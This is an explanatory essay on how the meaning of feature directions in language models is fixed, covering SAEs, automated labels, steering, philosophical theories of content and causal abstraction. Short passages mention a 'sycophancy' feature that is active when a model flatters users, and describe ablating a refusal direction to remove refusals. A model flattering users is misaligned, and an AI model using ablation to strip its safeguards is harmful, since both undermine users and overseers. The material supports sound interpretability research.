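# What fixes the meaning of a feature direction in a language model: behaviour, naturalness or charity

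## What is a feature direction, and what would it be for one to mean something?

A feature direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one property or concept. They have given such directions labels like "refusal", "evil", "true" and "Golden Gate Bridge", and use them to monitor a model, to alter what it writes, and as evidence about what it knows or intends. The direction itself is a list of numbers, and the label was supplied by a person or another program. What would make a label correct is a question about meaning, and philosophers were arguing over an older version of it, about human minds and languages, decades before the first large language model.

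### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It first turns each input token into a list of numbers, then processes these lists in a series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. The list computed for one token at one layer is an activation. A list of three numbers defines a point in three-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Activations range from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and they define arrows in the same way, in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers call this space activation space.

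Each layer of a transformer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. So it makes sense to stop a model halfway and ask about the parts of an activation. They came from the original list or from earlier layers, and later layers may or may not use them.

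Researchers look for meaning in directions rather than in single entries of the list. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, the entries would change but the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no more reason to expect entry 512 to have a meaning than to expect a weighted sum of several entries to have one.

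### Reading a direction and changing it

The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a unit direction, meaning that its length is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. An activation's projection on this direction is how far the activation extends along it. We compute the projection by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For the activation (2, 1, 0), this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. The activation (−0.8, 0.6, 5) has a projection of 0 on the same direction, even though its last entry is large.

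Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding three times the direction, (1.8, 2.4, 0), changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4, 0) and raises its projection to 5.0. All later layers then compute from the altered activation. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge.

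Ablation removes an activation's existing component along the direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Here, subtracting the component 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose projection is 0. According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), the usual procedure comes from Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal and removes the direction at every token in every layer. Ablation tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour. Steering tests whether adding more of it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and a direction can pass one test but fail the other.

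### Where the directions come from

The simplest way to find a direction uses two sets of text that differ in one property, such as harmful and harmless requests. Researchers run the model on both, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the averages are (3, 5, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the difference of means is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) again. Researchers can also use a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", but averaging over many examples gives more robust steering vectors, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026).

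A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, with one weight per entry. Training adjusts the weights until the sum is high for examples with a given property and low for examples without it. Researchers then treat the list of weights as the direction. A successful probe shows that information about the property can be read from the activations at that layer, but not whether the model uses it.

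Both methods start from a label: someone chooses "harmful" or "true" and then looks for a direction to go with it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order. It is a separate two-layer network that rewrites each activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where b is a constant list, the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, and the f's are strengths that cannot fall below zero. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total strength of the f's, and this last penalty drives most of them to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million dictionary entries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet; the Golden Gate Bridge direction is one of the results. On average fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the sums accounted for at least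 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves room for a good deal that the dictionary missed. The labels come last, after someone has looked at the texts on which an entry is most active and tried to say what they have in common.

It is tempting to treat the three methods as rival estimates of one thing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that they are not. A difference of means is a displacement, a step from one place in activation space to another, whereas a probe is a rule for measuring places. To see why this matters, rewrite every activation with its first entry doubled, as one might switch from metres to half-metres. The displacement (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0). A probe with the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) has to become (0.3, 0.8, 0) if it is to give the same scores as before. The two lists agreed under one description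 and disagree under another. (An SAE contains objects of both sorts, since its first layer measures and its dictionary supplies the steps.)

Yao and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in the refusal experiments of Arditi and colleagues, who added their vector at full length when steering but scaled it to length 1 before ablating, so that only the line it lay on mattered. Both interventions worked, and neither was a mistake. But "the refusal direction" referred to a vector in the first case and a line in the second, and anyone who asks what the direction means should know which one is in question.

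All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the claim that neural networks represent properties of their inputs as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025 alone. They distinguish a strong version, on which every feature a network uses has its own linear direction, from a weak version, on which some features do. The strong version looks false. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which requires two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute and predicts little, because success with one concept in one model doesn't guarantee success with another concept or in another model.

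SAEs also rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can have more feature directions than dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) overlap heavily, so adding one unit along the first raises the projection on the second by 0.6. The overlaps can be far smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, but part of what a researcher measures along one direction may still come from features along others.

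Even where the linear hypothesis holds, it doesn't determine which concept a direction stands for. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the researchers kept the same model but labelled the stones "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

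### Vehicle, content and label

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for two things. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher for an interpretability audience, collects examples of both. In some passages, features are parts of a network, connected by weights. In others, sometimes from the same papers, they are properties of the input, such as a dog's snout, that parts of the network respond to. Philosophers distinguish the two by calling the internal item that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the territory is the content. A feature direction is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge is a possible content for it. The direction's label is someone's hypothesis about that content, and it can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the model.

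In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt an account from the philosophical literature on which a representation has the function of carrying information about something outside the system and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. An internal state that varies with the world but lacks this function is not a vehicle. Williams and colleagues then ask what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A theory of content is an answer to that question.

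Contents also come in different kinds, and one of the wrong kind can mislead. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, such as *cat*, from propositions, which can be true or false, and both from attitudes such as belief, desire and supposition, which a system takes towards a proposition. Suppose a monitor shows that the directions for "kill" and "humans" are both active. The model might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and the two concepts alone don't show which. Knowing the whole proposition wouldn't be enough either. A system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe that it has happened or have it as a goal, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to switch the system off.

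Some labels may not describe anything a direction represents. Chalmers's example is an SAE feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. Similarly, the direction might indicate a disposition to flatter, as a flushed face indicates a fever, without representing sycophancy to any later part of the computation.

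A direction has content only if its activations can be mistaken. A thermometer that shows 20 degrees in a room at 15 can be wrong only because its reading stands for the temperature of the room, not for whatever pushed the mercury up. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge direction were nearly all on references to that bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. If the direction's content is the Golden Gate Bridge, its activation on a passage about another bridge may be a misrepresentation, but if its content is whatever activates it, that includes the other bridge, and no activation could be a mistake.

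Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may track confidence, or closeness to a central example. The SAE may have separated the directions imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere, or the label may be slightly off. To tell the model's errors from the labeller's, we need an account of what fixes a direction's content. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of her conditions for representation. Chalmers thinks any theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but he doesn't think this requirement helps determine what the content is.

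### Karl, and Karl as a computer

David Lewis posed the general form of this problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what his smallest parts are doing, what causes what inside him, and his physical history. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from these facts alone.

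Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how an investigator could discover them. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe or mean. On this view, if the physical facts leave two interpretations equally good, there is nothing further to discover, and the meaning is to that extent indeterminate. Getting from the physical facts to an interpretation requires constraints, and Lewis gives six, drawn from common sense about persons. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, is that he should mostly believe what he ought to believe. Lewis later thought, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had framed the problem too individualistically, since Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being.

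Donald Davidson, whose version of radical interpretation Lewis was answering, allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Lewis also allowed facts about Karl's internal states, and feature directions can count as evidence only if he was right. Chalmers applies Lewis's version to machines and calls it computational interpretation. The task is to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody has such a record of a human being, but the developers of a language model have something close to it, and they can rerun the model under altered conditions as often as they like. They still lack a complete theory for deriving the contents of the model's states from that record.

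Interpreting a feature direction is a smaller problem of the same type, in which we are given everything about the network and must work out what one direction represents. Researchers currently mostly use the activation criterion, on which a direction means whatever reliably activates it. On the behavioural criterion, a direction means whatever best accounts for its causal effects on the model's later processing and outputs. The naturalness criterion selects the more natural category among contents that fit the evidence about equally well. The charity criterion selects the content that makes the model's outputs mostly true or reasonable.

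## Does a direction mean what activates it or what it causes?

Researchers mostly use the activation criterion because it is easy to apply with a language model. A large SAE has millions of directions, too many for any team to name by reading the texts that activate each one, so language models have written most of the labels now in use.

### How a direction gets its label

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established this procedure in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's layers, but the procedure works for any direction. Later researchers extended it to SAEs, as Feldhus and Kopf (2025) describe in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*.

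The researchers run the model over a large collection of text and keep the passages on which the direction is most active. They give these to a second language model, which describes in a few words what the passages have in common, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". To score the description, they give it to another model, the simulator, along with new passages. The simulator predicts how active the direction will be on each token, without access to the real activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect description would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

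Most labels in that first study scored badly. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to SAEs. High scores are also hard to interpret. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing more than the quality of the label. SAEs trained on networks with random weights can also score fairly well. Other scoring methods drop the simulator and check whether the direction is more active on passages that fit the label than on other passages.

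All these scores compare a label with inputs. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) observe in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels made this way do not depend on what the direction does to the model's output. This is not a defect if the activation criterion is right, because a label can then be wrong only about what activates the direction.

### Horses, and cows at night

The idea behind the activation criterion comes from informational theories of content, on which a state represents what it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

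I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is our average uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose a direction is active on half of all passages, so that H(X) is 1 bit. If it is active on exactly the passages that mention horses, knowing whether a passage mentions horses leaves no uncertainty about whether the direction is active, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the direction is equally likely to be active whether or not a passage mentions horses, the mutual information is 0. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it is the same whichever of the two we use to predict the other. Representation must involve something more, because a direction can represent horses without horses representing the direction.

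Error is a more serious difficulty for the view that a state represents whatever activates it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, explains the problem with a standard example. Someone looks out of a window at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. The state that normally responds to horses has responded to a cow, so on this view its content is *horse, or cow at night*. The animal outside fits that content, which makes the state correct. The same reasoning turns any error into a correct representation of a longer disjunction. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed against informational theories in the 1980s. One well-known version of the theory rules out error from the start. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state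 can carry the information that there is a horse only if there is one.

Automated scoring has the same problem. Suppose a direction is active on 1,000 passages, of which 950 are about horses and 50 about cows at night. The label "horse" accounts for 950 of the activations, and the label "horse, or cow at night" accounts for all of them. A score that rewards predictive fit will therefore rank the second label higher. In practice the labelling model usually writes "horse" anyway, because it tends to produce short descriptions of familiar things, but then that tendency, rather than the activation criterion, determines the label.

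Fodor's own solution was that one connection depends on the other. Cows at night set off the horse state only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, but horses could still set it off if cows stopped. It is hard to see how to run this test on a trained network, where the same weights may serve both connections.

The dialogue's argument also affects how we interpret polysemantic directions, which respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers usually take this pattern to show that a direction has several meanings or that the SAE has failed to separate them. But a direction that means only *horse* would look just as polysemantic if the network often mistook other things for horses. We can't tell from its activations alone which of these has happened.

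### "Coffee" and "coffin"

Ronge and colleagues tested automated labels on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They used a published SAE for each layer, each with about 32,000 features, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels fit their features well. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

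A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but on a passage about coffee shops and funerals it was active on both "coffee" and "coffin". The researchers then steered against it, with a coefficient of −20, while the model continued a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote "coffin" and the steered model wrote "casket", a different word for the same object. So the direction seems to concern the letters "coff" rather than the drink or the box. A feature labelled with the word "Morocco" behaved similarly. It was active on "morsel" and "morals", and when the researchers amplified it on the prompt "My day starts", the model wrote "morning" three times and never mentioned Morocco.

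These two cases are less damaging to the activation criterion than they may seem. The inputs fit "coff" better than "coffee", and a labeller who had looked at more of them could have noticed. Here the activations and effects match each other but not the label. The evidence also comes from a few chosen prompts, and Ronge and colleagues do not claim that their examples are representative.

Their other results suggest that careless labelling is common. One feature with a label about climate change was active on over 96% of all tokens. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active in "cup of poison". Layer 18 had five features with coffee labels, among them one for cafés and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all the terms. Only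 two of the five lists activated the feature they were written for more than the other four. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but differed in what activated them and in what they did when amplified.

### Trying to break the label "reasoning"

A "reasoning" label is harder to check than a coffee label, which anyone can test by typing in a few words, because step-by-step reasoning also has a recognisable style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tried to separate the reasoning from the style. Earlier studies had found "reasoning features" by running a model on worked-out solutions and on ordinary text, then keeping the SAE features that were much more active on the solutions. Ma and colleagues did the same with several open models, including two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and kept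 the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning text.

They then took ordinary web text and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature, such as three single words or one short phrase. They argued that these insertions should hardly affect a feature that represents reasoning. They measured the effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. For example, if a feature's activation averages 2 on the plain text and 3 with the insertions, and the spread is 2, d is 0.5.

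In the 14 combinations of their main results, the insertions raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. This range includes every rise with a d of at least 0.2, which is conventionally a small effect. Large effects, with a d of 0.8 or more, occurred in 23% to 66% of the features. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classed each feature by the one that affected it most, which raises the figures.

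Ma and colleagues next took the features that had passed the insertion test, up to 20 for each combination, and had Gemini 3 Pro, another language model, guess what each one responded to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample, in up to ten rounds. One was non-reasoning text that activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the original reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase that preserved the reasoning but kept the feature's activation below 5% of that maximum. They tested 248 features and judged none of them to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

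Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this from SAEs. Suppose the activation for a reasoning passage has two parts. One is a cue of length 1 along a single direction, for a word like "wait". The other also has length 1, but it is spread at random over 100 directions, because people can word the same reasoning in many ways, so each of the 100 gets about 0.1. With directions at right angles to one another, the SAE's penalty on total strength amounts to subtracting a fixed quantity from every strength and setting anything smaller to zero. If that quantity is 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and nearly all of the 100 small parts vanish. On average, the share of the spread-out part's squared length that survives is at most

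√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u,

where u is the quantity subtracted divided by the typical size of one small part. Here u is 2 and the bound is about 5%. Spreading the same total over more directions makes each part smaller and u larger, and the bound falls exponentially. The argument is an idealisation, since it assumes a dictionary that already contains the right directions and leaves out how SAEs learn, but it gives a reason why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the reasoning.

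The counterexamples show that these features don't track reasoning reliably. On the activation criterion, it follows that they don't mean *reasoning*. It doesn't follow if a direction can be in error, because a feature might represent reasoning and misfire on text that merely sounds like it, just as the horse state misfires on cows. Few detectors of any kind would withstand ten rounds of deliberate attempts to fool them. I suspect that most of the features detect style, but showing this would require evidence of what the model does when they misfire.

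The study provides little evidence on that question. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in the larger Gemma model and tested it on two benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Their abstract calls the changes minimal, which is accurate only for the last of these. But the drops tell us little about what the features mean, because the researchers added each direction at twice its maximum activation on the reasoning texts, and an addition that large can damage a model's performance whatever the direction represents.

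### What the rest of the network does with it

We apply the behavioural criterion by comparing what each candidate meaning predicts about steering and ablation. If a direction means *horse*, then adding it should make the later layers process an input as they process inputs about horses, and ablating it should make them process an input about horses as if it weren't about horses. The right meaning is the candidate whose predictions are most accurate over many prompts.

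This gives us a way to recognise a mistake. In the dialogue on misrepresentation, a network that removes noise from pictures has to clean up a picture of a cow at night. If its horse direction is active and it then paints a horse, it has treated a cow as a horse, and the activation was an error. In a contrasting case from a reader's comment on the dialogue, someone whose state led them to expect brown fur or black-and-white patches, with even odds, would have been representing *horse, or cow at night*. We can tell the two contents apart by what the activation causes.

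Yetman explains why a theory of content must take some account of how information is used. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the kind of ink available where it was printed. The map's owner uses the information about the streets to decide where to turn, but doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit this information, and the state helps cause behaviour that deals with the thing across varying circumstances.

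There are two main philosophical versions of the idea that use fixes content. In conceptual-role theories, a state's content depends on its role in the system's thinking, such as which other states it leads to. In Ruth Millikan's theory, content depends on the needs of whatever uses the state, which depend on a history of selection. The dialogue illustrates her notion of function with the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so only pumping is the heart's function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating horses even when a cow triggers it.

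For a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. On Millikan's theory, a direction's meaning would therefore depend on which of its effects training preserved it for. The behavioural criterion is simpler and uses only the effects the direction has now. The two could give different answers for a direction that training shaped for one job but that happens to do another in a new setting.

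Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into conditions that an experimenter can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three of them:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

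One of Harding's invented examples concerns BERT, an early language model that has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. For this explanation to be right, BERT's activations must carry information about parts of speech, its later layers must use that information to judge grammar, and the activation for "waltzes" must lead those layers to process the word as they would a verb. To test whether the layers use the information, Harding proposes removing it from an activation while leaving the rest unchanged. To test for misrepresentation, she proposes altering or correcting what the activation indicates. If the explanation is right, correcting the activation to indicate that "waltzes" is a noun should tend to make BERT accept the sentence.

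Harding's conditions cover both what activates a direction and what it causes. Information concerns how inputs affect the direction, use concerns how the direction affects outputs, and an activation is in error when the two don't match. She offers the conditions as building blocks that different theories of content can adapt, and leaves open whether they are strictly necessary.

Yetman would drop misrepresentation from the list. Harding wants it because a system's representations should explain its failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that a driver who uses only the highways does as well with a map that is wrong about everything else as with a perfect map, and that someone can fail with a perfect map by reading it upside down. So success depends on how a system uses its representations as well as on how accurate they are. I think this shows that performance is a poor measure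 of error, but not that we can do without the possibility of error. Without it, we couldn't tell the model's mistakes from the labeller's.

### How often the two answers differ

The choice of criterion would hardly matter in practice if what activates a direction always matched its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the usual labels from top-activating texts, they made labels from outputs by two methods. In one, they amplified a feature and noted which tokens became more probable. In the other, they took the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for each token in its vocabulary, and applied it directly to the feature's direction. A language model then described the list of tokens that each method produced.

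Each label went through two tests. The input test checks whether texts that fit the label activate the feature, and the output test checks whether steering with the feature produces text that fits the label. Labels based on activating texts often failed to capture what a feature did when amplified, and labels based on outputs did better at this. Combinations of all three methods did best on both tests. The output-based labels were often more abstract than the input-based ones, and in some cases the two together suggested a meaning that neither suggested alone.

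The combined labels may have succeeded because each feature has one meaning and more evidence helps us find it. Alternatively, many features may need one description for what activates them and another for what they cause, so a label that includes both passes both tests.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. The researchers gave each feature an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the model's input, and an output score, for how clearly it affects the model's output. Few features scored high on both. When they discarded features with low output scores, steering with the remaining ones worked two to three times better. A label based on activations is therefore a poor guide to which feature to use for steering.

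Templeton and colleagues had already noticed something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and colleagues report that a feature's activation there predicted the effect of ablating it much less well than an estimate based on its influence on the output did. The clearest case in Ronge and colleagues' own work is a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which was active on "Racing Pigeon". When they amplified it on the prompt "An example for a bird is", the model's answer changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at all three strengths they tried.

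Such mismatches are unsurprising in a system that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. For example, a direction might be active after "The capital of France is" and raise the probability of "Paris". Its activators suggest that it represents a question about France, and its effects suggest that it represents the answer. The network has to turn the question into the answer somewhere between input and output, and a direction in the middle may represent both. Philosophers also distinguish states that are supposed to fit the world, such as beliefs, from states that the world is supposed to fit, such as desires. What activates a direction seems to be a guide to belief-like content, and what it causes seems to be a guide to desire-like content.

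One could require that a direction be activated by the same concept it affects in the output. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition by the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, on which part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. This is a sensible standard for a label that people will rely on, but a demanding one for a theory of content. If Arad and colleagues' scores fairly measure the two requirements, most SAE features would fail the definition and represent nothing, including many that evidently do something in the model.

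The behavioural criterion has its own difficulties. One is that a feature's effect can change with the strength of the intervention. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a tennis feature with a coefficient of 1, the model changed its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it chose tennis only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to fail. It is implausible that the first feature means *soccer* when weak and *tennis* when strong, so a content has to account for the effects over a range of strengths. Effects within the range that the model reaches by itself should count for more than effects far outside it. We also need limits on how we match internal states to contents, because without them the causal evidence can be made to fit almost anything.

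### Harmful, or to be refused?

Even when steering works perfectly, it can fail to show which of two meanings a direction has. Arditi and colleagues computed their "refusal" direction from harmful and harmless requests, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction might represent that the request is harmful, which then leads the model to refuse, or it might represent nothing about the request and work as an instruction to refuse. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so both labels fit the texts that usually activate the direction and the usual result of steering.

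*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines requests for which harmfulness and refusal diverge, such as harmless ones that a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and the last token before the model's reply, which differ because chat models insert a few fixed tokens between request and reply. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while just before the reply they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. Taking a difference of means at each place gave a harmfulness direction from the first and a refusal direction from the second.

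So far this is evidence about what activates the directions. Their effects on ordinary requests don't distinguish them, because a model may refuse a harmless request after steering with either one. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question. They followed the request with a question about whether it was harmful. A model that takes a request to be harmful will normally open its reply with something like "no". When the model has to say whether the request is harmful, the same judgement leads to "yes". The two hypotheses now make different predictions for a harmless request:

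| If adding the direction means | Reply to the request itself | Reply when asked whether the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *this request is harmful* | a refusal | "yes" |
| *refuse* | a refusal | "no", or no answer |

Steering with the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". Steering with the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at "no", even though it made the model refuse when it was given the request alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction causes refusal without changing that judgement.

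But a model that says "no" when asked whether a recipe is harmful has answered the question correctly rather than refused it, and would have given the same answer without steering. If the refusal direction were an instruction to refuse, we might expect the model to decline with something like "I can't help with that". An unchanged "no" is compatible with that instruction, but also with a direction that favours negative words at the start of a reply, or with one that has no effect on questions of this sort. One could distinguish these by adding the direction when the correct answer is "yes" and checking whether the model gives a false "no", refuses to answer, or still says "yes".

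The objection doesn't apply to the harmfulness direction. If that direction only promoted refusals or negative words, adding it should have made "no" more likely, but the model moved towards "yes". The same direction led to opposite words in the two settings, and a judgement that the request is harmful explains both. This is much better evidence for a label than a list of harmful requests that activate the direction, or a count of refusals after steering. But instead of harmfulness, the direction might represent that a request is of the kind the developers trained the model to refuse. The model would presumably also say "yes" if asked whether such a request is harmful.

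## Why can the same effects fit several meanings?

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a statement is true. One variable in its middle layers is 1 for "Paris is in France" and 0 for "Paris is in Spain", and the later layers turn a 1 into "yes" and a 0 into "no". The obvious interpretation is that 1 means *true*, 0 means *false*, and the later layers follow the rule "answer yes if the statement is true". Another interpretation is that 1 means *false*, 0 means *true*, and the later layers answer "yes" when the variable indicates *false*. Switching between these interpretations changes nothing in the network, and both predict the same answer to every question and the same result whenever a researcher forces the variable to 0 or 1.

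The swapped interpretation is perverse, since it implies that the model gets every statement wrong halfway through and then corrects itself. But the variable's effects give us no reason to reject it. We could reject it because the variable is 1 when statements are true, but that is evidence about what activates the variable rather than its effects. We could also reject it because no sensible interpretation makes a model wrong about everything, but that is an appeal to charity. So the behavioural criterion can't rule out the swapped interpretation by itself.

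### Permutations and "quus"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about whole languages in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose Ann is tall and Bob is short. We can reinterpret the names so that "Ann" refers to Bob and "Bob" refers to Ann, and reinterpret "tall" so that it applies to anyone whose counterpart under this swap is tall. "Tall" now applies to Bob, because his counterpart is Ann, so "Ann is tall" is still true and "Bob is tall" is still false. The same method works for any number of objects, however we shuffle them, as long as we adjust every predicate to match. Even a complete list of a language's true sentences therefore doesn't determine what its words refer to.

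One objection is that "Ann" refers to Ann because she causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that "causes" is also a word in the language, so the same shuffle reinterprets it. Many philosophers think he confused the causal relation with our sentences about it. Lewis replied that more natural categories make better referents. The two-value example is harder to dismiss as a confusion about words, because in it we already know every effect that the variable has.

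Saul Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns cases that have never come up. He defines "quus" as a function that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only added numbers below 57, everything they have done with the "+" sign fits both plus and quus. Kripke asks what makes it true that they meant plus, so that their answer to "68 + 57" ought to be 125 rather than 5.

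We can test a network by typing in "68 + 57". An answer of 125 rules out quus, but other functions differ from plus only at larger numbers, and we can't test every number. An answer of 5 is also ambiguous, because the network might be computing quus correctly or making a mistake in addition. Kripke raised this problem for the idea that a person's dispositions determine what they mean. People are disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions can't determine which answers are correct.

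### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interpretability researchers use causal abstraction to make precise the claim that an internal state plays the role of some variable. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can translate the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second pair matches, then answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

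We test a network against this algorithm by interchange interventions. Run the algorithm on a base input in which both pairs match, so that the answer is "yes". Then run it on a source input whose first pair doesn't match, take the value of B₁ from that run, and insert it into the base run. B₁ is now 0 while B₂ is still 1, so the answer changes to "no". We do the same to the network, using whichever part of its activation supposedly corresponds to B₁, and see whether its answer changes to "no" as well. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests that the network passes:

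IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tried).

A network that gives the algorithm's answer after 950 of 1,000 swaps has an IIA of 95%. If the two answers are equally common, guessing would score about 50%.

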